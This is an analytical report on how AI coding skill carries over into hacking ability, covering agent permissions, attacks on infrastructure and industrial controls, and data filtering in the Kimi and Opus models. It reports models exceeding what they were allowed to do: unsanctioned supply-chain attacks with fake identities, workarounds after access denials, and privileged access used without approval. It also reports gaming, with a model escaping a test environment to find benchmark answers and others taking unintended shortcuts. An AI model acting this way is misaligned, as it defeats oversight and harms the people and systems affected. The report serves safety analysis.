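Models can keep working for much longer when a computer can check their results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify. In AISI's hardened network, GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for about 15 hours without human help. These models are newer than those in the June tests, but the kind of task matters too. A proof checker rejects a wrong step immediately, whereas an expenses system may accept a wrong account code, leaving the agent to build on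 its mistake.

Some of the damage agents cause falls outside their assigned task. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, one agent uploaded a project along with a secret access key that someone had left in a file. Another used up a computer's remaining disk space with audio files. In about a third of 216 runs, the agents bypassed the user interface, for example by pulling data from the browser's internals. This can skip the warnings and checks that the interface is meant to provide, though many programmers would consider it a sensible shortcut.

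OpenAI tested for such behaviour in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project-management and sales software. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but left a safe way to finish each task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these rates of bad outcomes, with and without a written policy telling the model when to ask for approval:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
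|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI chose difficult cases, so these are not the rates that ordinary users would see. They show that a model can become more careful as it becomes more skilled, since GPT-6 Astra is the better computer operator and made unauthorised transactions less often. But when OpenAI simulated the model's use on its employees' coding tasks, the model sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated processes broader permissions than they needed.

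### From skill to power

A model that can only write text depends on a person to act on what it writes. With computer use, the model can itself take any action that a computer can carry out, such as sending messages, paying bills, placing orders, hiring freelancers and renting servers. Operating pumps and power stations involves further difficulties. Once an account exists, renting a server takes little more than coding, because a cloud company will start one in response to a single command. Opening the account may involve web forms, a confirmation code and a bank card.

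The ability to operate a computer through its screen matters because it lets a model use software whose makers never planned for AI. Until recently, a developer usually had to connect a model to each application through an API, a channel for requests from other programs. Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that GPT-6 Astra can work through the same windows as a person. The number of systems it can affect therefore depends much less on which ones developers have connected it to.

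An AI could also earn money by doing ordinary jobs. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The index measures the quality of the work, but earning money would also require finding clients, winning their trust and collecting payment.

Official evaluations contain warning signs about what models do unattended. OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model was assigned only a hacking evaluation but also carried out attacks that nobody had authorised. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models, and it created fake identities in the process. A language model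 simulated the entire environment, and AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks, so the tests show what the model attempts, not whether it would succeed. They also fall far short of showing that a model can acquire money and servers and keep itself running.

### Whether permissions are the real limit

These systems may now be limited by access and permission rather than skill. An agent without a bank account can't pay anyone, however well it operates the bank's website. A bank may ask for a passport, and an employer can require a manager to approve every purchase. If such rules are the main limit, becoming better at using computers would give these systems little additional power.

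OpenAI's workplace tests partly support this view. A written policy alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. But a policy works only if the model follows it. Using an account that can't make payments also restricts a model that ignores the policy, unless the model finds a workaround.

Models sometimes look for ways around restrictions. OpenAI tested models in simulated jobs, starting each run just after the model had met a barrier, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried another way to reach the same goal in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. In a separate test where a second AI had refused a command, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get past the refusal. These situations were mostly low-stakes, and the rates are for attempts, not successes. But a model's hacking skill affects how many barriers will hold, so how well permissions limit a model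 depends partly on that skill.

Having a person approve every action would take a lot of time. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0. A supervisor who spent ten seconds on each would need 53 minutes per task, more than half the time a person needs to do the median task by hand. Companies therefore ask for approval only when an action seems important, which requires a way to identify those actions. In OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reviews certain commands, so part of the supervision is already automatic.

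Users also grant agents access, because agents are of little use without it. In September, OpenAI introduced always-on agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra. An outsider can sometimes use an agent's access by hiding instructions in a web page or an email. The security company Gray Swan found that such attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios when the attacker had 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

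Identity checks are probably the firmest of these limits, especially when they require a person to appear with a document, because coding skill can't supply a face or a passport. An AI could still use an account that a real person had opened, such as its employer, an accomplice or the victim of a theft.

Like safeguards, permissions can prevent or delay harm without delaying the ability itself. They are also likely to be loosest where AI research takes place, because an agent needs servers, code repositories and a computing budget to run experiments.

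## From computer networks to physical infrastructure

Engineers use the term "operational technology" for computers that control equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers, to distinguish them from the information technology that handles email, accounts and websites. An AI that took over operational technology could cut off a city's electricity or water. Coding skill helps with any attack on infrastructure, but it helps more against some targets than others.

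### Three kinds of target

Digital infrastructure is software that other software depends on. It includes cloud services, which rent out computers and storage, and software supply chains, which are the shared code libraries and update systems that thousands of programs use. Attacking it takes very little beyond general software skill. When AISI compared how well several frontier models found weaknesses in a cloud system, one model found a configuration mistake that would let an ordinary user reach other people's data in five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route, but the model found it for less than £150 in tokens. The July intrusion at Hugging Face was also an attack on digital infrastructure.

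A water company's office network looks much like any other company's, with staff accounts, email and billing. Attacking it again takes mostly general software skill, plus stealth and some knowledge of the organisation. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, tested 18 American and Chinese models on a realistic company network for its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), and scored them from the network's logs. Seventeen got in, and one of those carried out the whole attack.

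Operational technology is less familiar to programmers. Its basic device, according to AFCEA, a military electronics association, is the programmable logic controller, a specialised computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as breakers and gas valves. A controller's program is usually far simpler than a web browser, but knowing what it does to the machinery is difficult.

| Target | How much is general software skill | What else an attacker needs |
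|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Nearly all | Knowledge of how the service is set up |
| A utility's office network | Most | Stealth and knowledge of the organisation |
| Operational technology | Most of the work of reaching the controllers, much less of the work of causing damage | Knowledge of the physical process, its protocols and its safety systems, and a way to test the attack |

### From the office to the equipment

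*Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes et al., 2026) describes how companies for decades protected industrial systems mainly by keeping them isolated. These systems are becoming less isolated because managers want live production figures and suppliers want to maintain their machines remotely. Each connection added for these purposes also gives attackers a possible way in.

An attacker who controls the office network can look for one of these connections and use it to reach the computers where operators watch the process and engineers program the controllers. Many of these are ordinary Windows machines, so the attacker still needs much the same skills as on the office network. Anthropic saw an example in the summer of 2025, in a simulated attack that was part of its work on protecting critical infrastructure. When a tool for getting around a Windows security feature failed,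 Claude Sonnet 4, a model now well out of date, switched to another known technique.

Beyond those machines, the attacker must handle industrial protocols, the formats in which controllers exchange readings and commands. Some are published standards and don't seem to be a great obstacle. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025*, the company's account of its own product, reports that the company's AI agent finished in the top ten of an industrial capture-the-flag contest that used several of them. Other protocols belong to a single manufacturer, which may publish little about them. But working out an undocumented format from examples is a common software task, so a strong coder has a good start here too.

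### What lasting damage requires

Suppose an attacker gains control of a pump that fills a town's water tank. Switching it off may have no effect for hours, because the tank is full and a second pump can take over. An alarm will probably bring someone to check. To do lasting harm, the attacker would have to understand how the pumps, tank and alarms work together. They may not be able to learn this from the controller's code, which may contain only a rule that one number must stay below another.

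Safety systems make physical damage harder to cause. Many plants have separate devices that shut equipment down when a reading becomes dangerous. Some are purely mechanical, such as a valve that opens under too much pressure, and no program can change them.

An attacker might try to deceive the plant's controllers or staff with false sensor readings. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) notes that such attacks can evade tools that monitor only network traffic. But the readings have to be believable. Temperature, pressure and flow depend on one another, so an attacker who doesn't know the physics may produce a combination that an experienced operator recognises as impossible.

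A coding agent can work by trial and error, but nobody can reset a power station after a failed attempt. A careful attacker therefore also needs equipment like the target's, or an accurate simulation, to test on.

Sources disagree about how much AI helps attackers meet these requirements. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, predicted that machine learning would help advanced attackers model an industrial process and so fail less often, but would not help less sophisticated attackers. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Alspach (2026) reports the opposite view from security experts, who say that the expertise and effort required used to discourage many attackers and that AI is dramatically lowering this barrier.

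The two views partly concern different technologies. CSET wrote before coding agents existed, about models that an attacker would train on data from the target. Anyone who can collect that data and use it well is already an advanced attacker. A modern language model already has knowledge from textbooks and manuals, and a beginner can ask it questions.

Learning how a plant works may be a smaller obstacle for an AI attacker than it was for human hackers. Companies often keep a plant's drawings and settings on the office network, where a model could steal them and read thousands of pages quickly. It could then write a simulation of the plant, which is largely a programming job. The model would still lack whatever the staff know but never wrote down, such as a valve that sticks or a repair that is missing from the drawings. The simulation would be wrong in those places, and the errors might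 not show up until the real attack.

### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Colonial Pipeline

Human attackers have disrupted infrastructure with very different amounts of industrial knowledge. Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, needed the most. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, perhaps a thousand, by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. It used several Windows zero-days to spread, but its makers also had to know in detail how the plant was arranged. Most experts believe the United States and Israel were responsible, and the two countries reportedly tested the program on centrifuges of the same type.

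In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the networks of three power companies before opening breakers through the operators' own control software. An AI that can operate unfamiliar programs through the screen already has much of the skill needed for that last step. Staff restored power within about six hours, largely by going to substations and working the switches by hand.

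A year later, attackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time their program sent commands directly to the grid equipment, using the equipment's own protocols. They knew these protocols well enough to cause a blackout, but the security company Dragos later concluded that they had also tried to cause lasting physical damage and failed because of mistakes in that part of the attack.

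The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 needed no industrial knowledge. They encrypted data on the company's office systems and demanded a ransom. Investigators found no sign that they had reached the controls of the pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down itself, partly to keep the attack from spreading, and fuel stopped flowing for about five days.

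An AI that could hack only office networks could therefore interrupt an essential service if the operator depended on those networks or could not be sure the attack had stopped there. The AI could not rely on this, because the operator would decide whether to shut down.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber range Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model begins with access to a small, undefended network, and some steps require it to get past ordinary computers before it reaches the control system.

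In April 2026, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary computer sections. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show any weakness at attacking operational technology. GPT-5.5 failed in the same part of the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so the range in effect tested both models on ordinary hacking.

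In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. The same version completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 6 of 10. The lower score may mean Cooling Tower is harder, but ten attempts at each range are too few to tell. If both were equally difficult for the model, a difference at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

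AISI didn't explain in its announcement of the result how the model got through the industrial part. The model may have worked out how the control system operated, or it may have found an unintended shortcut, as it did in dozens of ExploitGym attempts. If it used a shortcut, we could infer little from the result about whether it understood the equipment.

On either reading, the result suggests that the ability to attack industrial systems is closely linked to ordinary hacking skill. The only obstacle AISI had identified in April was in the conventional part of the network, and once a version of the model could get past it, that version sometimes got through the industrial steps too. The new version may also have improved in other ways. AISI could check by starting some attempts at the edge of the control system, so that skill with office computers would not affect the score.

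Newer models might do much better, but AISI's recent results don't settle this. AISI reported in December that the two Astra models had solved Zero Energy, which simulates a company's office and research network, despite its name.

### Industrial tests and attacks in 2026

Several security companies have run their own tests on industrial systems. In *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, Jones (2026) reported in September that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against controllers used by water utilities and other industries.

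In October, Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, described a larger study by the security company Frenos. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps to a particular objective, without carrying the plan out. Success varied enormously:

| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best models | about 90% |
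| Best non-American open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The study included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, or about 250 per model on average, so chance can't explain differences of this size. If skill at planning industrial attacks came automatically with general ability, we would expect the frontier models to have similar scores. However, the low scores may reflect refusals, especially since an open-weight model beat three frontier models. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody outside the company can compare these results with their coding scores. Its researchers used simple supporting software and think a better setup could have raised the scores.

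Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios that Booz Allen ran in its isolated industrial laboratory. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, the models reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when something blocked them, and they moved physical equipment.

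This is better evidence of skill than a written plan, because real machines responded. It also counts against the idea that unfamiliar industrial systems would delay models for long. But making a machine move takes much less knowledge than breaking it despite its safety devices. Booz Allen and Frenos also sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has warned that attackers are aiming AI-generated scripts at industrial controllers, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The article summarises a November report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. The attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices exposed to the internet. An attacker who can reach a controller directly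 over the internet doesn't have to get through an office network first.

Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt them. An AI that knows little about a plant might stop it by accident, but it could not choose or rely on the effect.

### Manual control and old equipment

The Ukrainian companies recovered quickly in 2015 because their staff could still run the grid by hand. Many operators could not do so for long. The coalition's report cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Others could presumably maintain part of their service, but an attack that disabled the controls for a week would leave most organisations unable to operate normally.

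Repairs may take far longer than that. In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), the equipment supplier Siemens Energy says that AI can exploit a vulnerability in 15 minutes, while utilities need months to recover. A long recovery makes an attack more damaging but no easier to carry out.

Old equipment makes many plants hard to protect. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that some systems have run for decades, were never designed with modern attacks in mind, and are hard to replace. Cutting some of them off from the rest of the network would cause serious problems.

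The same history has left plants with different mixtures of equipment, which gives them some protection, since a program written for one plant may do nothing at another. This used to be a strong defence, because skilled people had to study each target separately. AI reduces the work this takes. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that once attackers had access to an industrial network, AI could map it quietly without the time limits that human hackers face. Many copies of a model could also study many plants at once. Different industries often buy the same controllers, so the equipment is also less varied than it might seem.

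### How far physical attacks lag behind ordinary hacking

In AISI's tests, a model first completed the simulated company network in April 2026 and the industrial range in May. By October, models were moving equipment in a laboratory. The exact gap between the first two results means little, since it depends on when AISI received each version of Mythos Preview and how hard it had made the two ranges. But if industrial hacking required a separate set of rare skills, we would not expect a general-purpose model to manage both so close together.

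The delay before an AI can reliably cause lasting damage is probably longer, and nobody has measured it. None of these tests required a model to overcome the staff and safety systems of a working plant. Suppose a model reaches the control network in 90% of its attempts, but can cause lasting damage in only 5% of those successful attempts. It would cause lasting damage 4.5% of the time overall (0.9 × 0.05), and even perfect hacking would raise this only to 5%. Further progress would depend on knowledge of the plant's process and opportunities to test, which coding practice improves much less directly.

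Superhuman coding skill is therefore closely bundled with the ability to attack digital infrastructure and office networks, as in the Colonial Pipeline attack, and nearly as closely with the ability to reach industrial controls. It is less closely bundled with the ability to cause deliberate, lasting destruction. That gap would shrink if models became good at learning how a plant works from stolen documents and simulating what the documents leave out. Both tasks resemble what coding agents already do with unfamiliar software, so the delay before models can cause such destruction could be much shorter than the history of human attacks suggests.

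## Whether training can keep coding skill and remove hacking skill

If hacking skill comes bundled with coding skill, developers should find it hard to train a model to code well without also making it good at hacking. Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have tried. Moonshot's attempt, in October 2026, is the more direct test because the company trained the same model with and without material on attacks and published how well each version could hack.

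### Removing a skill and restricting its use

A developer can try to keep a model from having a skill, or can let it have the skill and control who uses it:

| Method | What the developer does | Does the model still have the skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes material on attacks before training | No, unless it can work the skill out from what remains |
| Unlearning | Trains a finished model to lose the skill | Often yes, in a form that a little more training brings back |
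| Refusals | Trains the model to turn down requests | Yes |
| Classifiers and access programmes | Blocks requests, or admits only vetted users | Yes |

A model with refusals and access limits still has both its coding and hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, that model's classifiers let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but block penetration testing and exploit writing, and vetted companies and researchers can get a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic can change these limits without retraining the model, because they don't alter its underlying skill.

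Restrictions do little once a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameter files needed to run and modify it, because anyone who downloads them can remove the restrictions.

Unlearning is meant to remove a capability from a model, but the result is often closer to training the model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a leading method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it reads dangerous text. The suppressed knowledge quickly came back when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Earlier studies had undone other unlearning methods within a few hundred training steps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. That leaves data filtering, which is meant to keep the model from acquiring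 the skill at all.

### Kimi K3 and the American models

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested it before Moonshot published the weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, they report that it was far behind the best American models at hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not reach the top level, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models reached it on an average of 20.

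Kimi K3 scored close to the 31% a model would get by crashing every target and going no further. It may have done better on some flaws and worse on others, but on average it stopped at about the point where an attacker's work starts to differ from an engineer's.

Its coding scores were much closer to those of American models. The table combines NVIDIA's list of Kimi K3's results with the American scores from earlier in the year:

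| Test | Skill | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 88.3% | GPT-5.5: 83.4%; Claude Opus 4.8: 82.7% |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 67.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 72.7% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 32.2% | Average of the leading models: 76.2% |
| The Last Ones | Attacking a company network | 17 of 32 steps | Average of the leading models: 28.5 steps |

The two gaps can be compared using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's odds on DeepSWE were about 1.3 times Kimi K3's, while the leading American models' odds on ExploitBench were nearly 7 times Kimi K3's.

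The comparison exaggerates the hacking gap because AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the American models that were best at hacking. Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that they did not name those models. GPT-5.5, which Kimi K3 beat at command-line work, had escaped V8's sandbox on only one flaw in May. Compared with models with similar coding scores, then, Kimi K3 was not unusually bad at hacking. The coding results also come from the companies, which may have used different settings.

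Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals don't explain its low score. The model was also not harmless, since it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and, in August, escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### Explanations for the gap

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain the results. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so anyone collecting its answers would get plenty of programming and very few exploits. If Kimi K3 was trained on those answers, it could have learned to code well without learning to attack, because the classifiers would in effect have filtered its training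 data.

This is probably not the full explanation, because Fable 5 went on sale in June, less than seven weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so its answers could have influenced only the last stage of training. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, but then those models' weaker hacking skill, rather than classifiers, would explain some of the gap.

Distillation from a filtered source should also produce a model that lacks basic attack techniques but handles long tasks well. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports nearly the opposite. Kimi K3 did well on short tasks, including browser exploitation and memory corruption, and was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. But it had no verified solutions on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real products with no planted flaws. Irregular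 concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models more in reliability and efficiency over long operations than in security knowledge.

If unreliability over long tasks were the whole problem, though, it should also have held back Kimi K3's coding. One possible explanation is that a programmer can use tests and error messages to correct mistakes, while an attacker may get no sign of being close to success.

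A general delay could account for part of the gap. AISI had estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. In July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. That puts Kimi K3 about five months behind in attacking networks, within AISI's range. But its coding scores suggest a shorter delay, so something else probably slowed its hacking. The American models may have had more practice at attacks, as Beren Millidge suspects of Mythos Preview.

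### One model with and without the hacking data

Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, makes it possible to test what practice at attacks contributes. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model, released in October, as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. The new practice covered hundreds of fields.

The model got better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training grew. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks among the practice tasks. Maier adds that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. It still got some practice, because a broad collection of programming tasks naturally includes security work.

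Moonshot removed the security material from both sources, kept the ordinary coding tasks and trained a second version the same way. It then tested both versions on writing exploits. Antipov (2026) describes the test in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, a Russian news report. The tasks reproduce real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the mail server Exim. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, then has up to three attempts to run its own code on the target and retrieve a hidden string.

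The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the filtered version 81.0%, and their predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3%. The filtered version, which Moonshot released, is far better at writing exploits than Kimi K3, even though Moonshot removed the hacking practice it could identify.

### How much the filter removed

The size of the filter's effect depends on the scale used to measure it. In percentage points, the unfiltered version scored 57.2 higher than Kimi K3 (90.5 − 33.3), and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or 17% of the gain.

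The other natural scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

| Model | Score | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered | 81.0% | 4.3 | 1.45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 9.5 | 2.25 |

On this scale the unfiltered version gained 2.94, and filtering removed 0.80, or 27% of the gain.

The two shares differ because test scores are capped at 100%, which leaves little room to gain percentage points near the top. Going from 81.0% to 90.5% halves the number of failures, which takes a large improvement, but it adds the same 9.5 points as going from 45% to 54.5%. Log-odds have no such cap, and in the formula behind capability indexes, a difference in log-odds is a difference in ability.

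The same filter could therefore also matter more against harder targets. If the unfiltered version solved only half of the tasks on a tougher test, and the differences in ability stayed the same, the filtered version would solve 31% and Kimi K3 5%. Filtering would then have removed 19 of the 45 percentage points gained, or 42%. The 17% figure is right for the targets that Moonshot chose, but it is a poor guide to well-defended ones.

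The filter's whole effect may be due to chance. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a fourth score from the same test, 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. All four scores match a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test is that small, the model solved two fewer tasks after filtering, and a difference at least that large would appear about a third of the time even if the filter did nothing. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit the scores and would make the effect somewhat more certain. The rise from Kimi K3 to the filtered version is much too large to be due to chance, even with 21 tasks.

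We can't attribute all of that rise to coding practice, because Kimi K3.1 Pro also practised finance, 3D modelling and many other kinds of work, any of which could have taught it to persist through a long task. On Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. In log-odds, the filtered model's improvement at exploits was about ten times as large. That ratio is rough, because the two tests may have different mixes of easy and hard tasks. But it fits Irregular's diagnosis that Kimi K3 already had most of the technical skill and couldn't yet apply it reliably. It also weakens the distillation explanation, because Kimi K3 didn't need new hacking examples to improve.

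The filter had two other weaknesses. Kimi K3.1 Pro was developed from Kimi K3, so it had presumably been trained on a good deal of material about attacks long before the filtering began. Moonshot's goal was also limited. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes its aim as not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a lower bar than removing all knowledge of hacking, and the company also argues that an open model helps organisations check their own software. A developer that filtered more strictly and from the start of training might remove much more.

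### The cost to coding and the chance of recovery

The model still programs well after filtering. Moonshot reports that the released version scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. None of these scores is for the unfiltered version, so they can't show whether filtering made the model slightly worse at programming.

A stricter filter would probably remove more coding skill too, because much of the same material teaches both skills. For example, a report of a missing length check can help an attacker exploit the flaw or an engineer fix it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a similar problem in ordinary text, where a few unwanted words in a harmless document can lead a filter to discard all of it. Token-level filtering removes only those words. That may help with a list of attack commands, but almost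 all of a debugging session that happens to end in an exploit is useful to a programmer.

It is unknown whether fine-tuning (a short round of further training) can restore the lost skill. Antipov points out that Moonshot offered no evidence of how well its filtering would resist an attempt. It may resist poorly, because the new owner would need to recover only 9.5 points, and the model already solves four fifths of the tasks, so it would produce plenty of successful attacks to learn from. In the CTF-Dojo experiments, a few hundred such examples made a much smaller model clearly better at security puzzles.

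Larger organisations have also built security models on purpose. The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a pipeline that generates security data and uses it in further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A group that could run such a pipeline on Kimi K3.1 Pro might well make it better at security tasks than the unfiltered version.

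### Why filtering works better in biology

O'Brien and colleagues had much more success with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A first filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that included the names of techniques for altering viruses. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, they used a classifier to review the documents flagged late in training and restored the harmless ones.

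The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and reasoning. On questions about dangerous biology, they did no better than chance when tested without being shown the possible answers. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text to try to teach them the missing material. The models still lagged behind the unfiltered one and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by other methods.

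That attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined group could run a much longer one. Still, later studies support the main finding. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing safeguards added after training. The paper also cites results on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, where filtering suppressed the unwanted subject more as models got larger. If that held at any size and for any subject, Moonshot's filter should have had a large effect on a model with trillions of parameters.

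Hacking probably differs because much of it is skill. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, such as which mutations appeared when a flu virus began to spread through the air between mammals. A model that has never read the answer can't work it out by reasoning alone, because finding it took an experiment. But a model writing an exploit can experiment for itself, for example by running a program in a debugger to see what lies beyond its 64 bytes of memory.

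One of their results supports this explanation. When the researchers gave a filtered model the relevant scientific abstract, it answered the questions well, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. A biology exam can require answers from memory, but a hacker can nearly always consult the target, which holds most of the information needed. Moonshot's test supplied the source code and a hint, and a real attacker can often download the same software.

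Biology also has clearer boundaries than coding, where no clear line separates the code attackers read from the code engineers read. Evo 2's developers could leave out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and still have plenty of DNA to train their model on.

The contrast is one of degree, because exploitation also involves facts and making a biological weapon also takes laboratory skill, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. A model that has never seen the published tricks for escaping a particular sandbox, for example, would have to reinvent them or find them online. O'Brien and colleagues also worked with small models that used no tools. A larger model with a search engine could look up many of the facts a filter had removed.

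### The case for separation and the case against it

Anthropic's Opus models provide the best evidence that developers can limit a model's hacking ability while improving its coding. ITPro reported that Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" hacking ability while training Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder described the resulting model as a big leap in coding, but its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

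Opus 5, which had no practice at attacks but matched Mythos 5 at AI research, continued the pattern in July. *It was in the system card*, by onyxdigital, describes a test in which models tried to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. In 250 attempts, Mythos 5 succeeded 221 times and Opus 5 131 times. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1, from the next generation, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's hacking tests. An AI developer could apparently choose to have an AI researcher with less ability to attack.

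The same Firefox test is also strong evidence against separating coding skill from hacking skill for long. Opus 4.8, which also had no practice at attacks, succeeded only 22 times. One generation of general improvement therefore raised the number of exploits sixfold and closed 55% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Withholding practice probably accounts for less than the remaining 45%, because Mythos-level models are reportedly also larger.

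To keep coding and hacking skill separate over time, developers would have to remove more hacking skill from each new model than general training adds. Neither company managed that. Opus 5 was much better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8, and Moonshot's filtered model gained 47.7 points over Kimi K3, while the filter removed only 9.5. Opus 4.7 did better by this standard, but only for one release. Filtering from the start of pretraining could work better still, but neither Moonshot's comparison nor the Opus results test it.

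In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a strong coder but weak at exploits. About three months later, its filtered successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was good at them. This does not show that the successor has caught up with the best American models, and Moonshot says it remains behind the best closed models. Moonshot's test is also much easier than ExploitBench, since Kimi K3 wrote complete exploits for a third of Moonshot's tasks and for none of the V8 flaws. Running the filtered and unfiltered versions on ExploitBench would show whether filtering has more effect on well-defended software, as the log-odds calculation suggests it might. For less protected targets, the Kimi results suggest that exploit writing can trail coding by some months, and that further general training can close most of that gap even after a developer removes the hacking data it can find.

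## How bundling changes the expected gap before other dangerous capabilities

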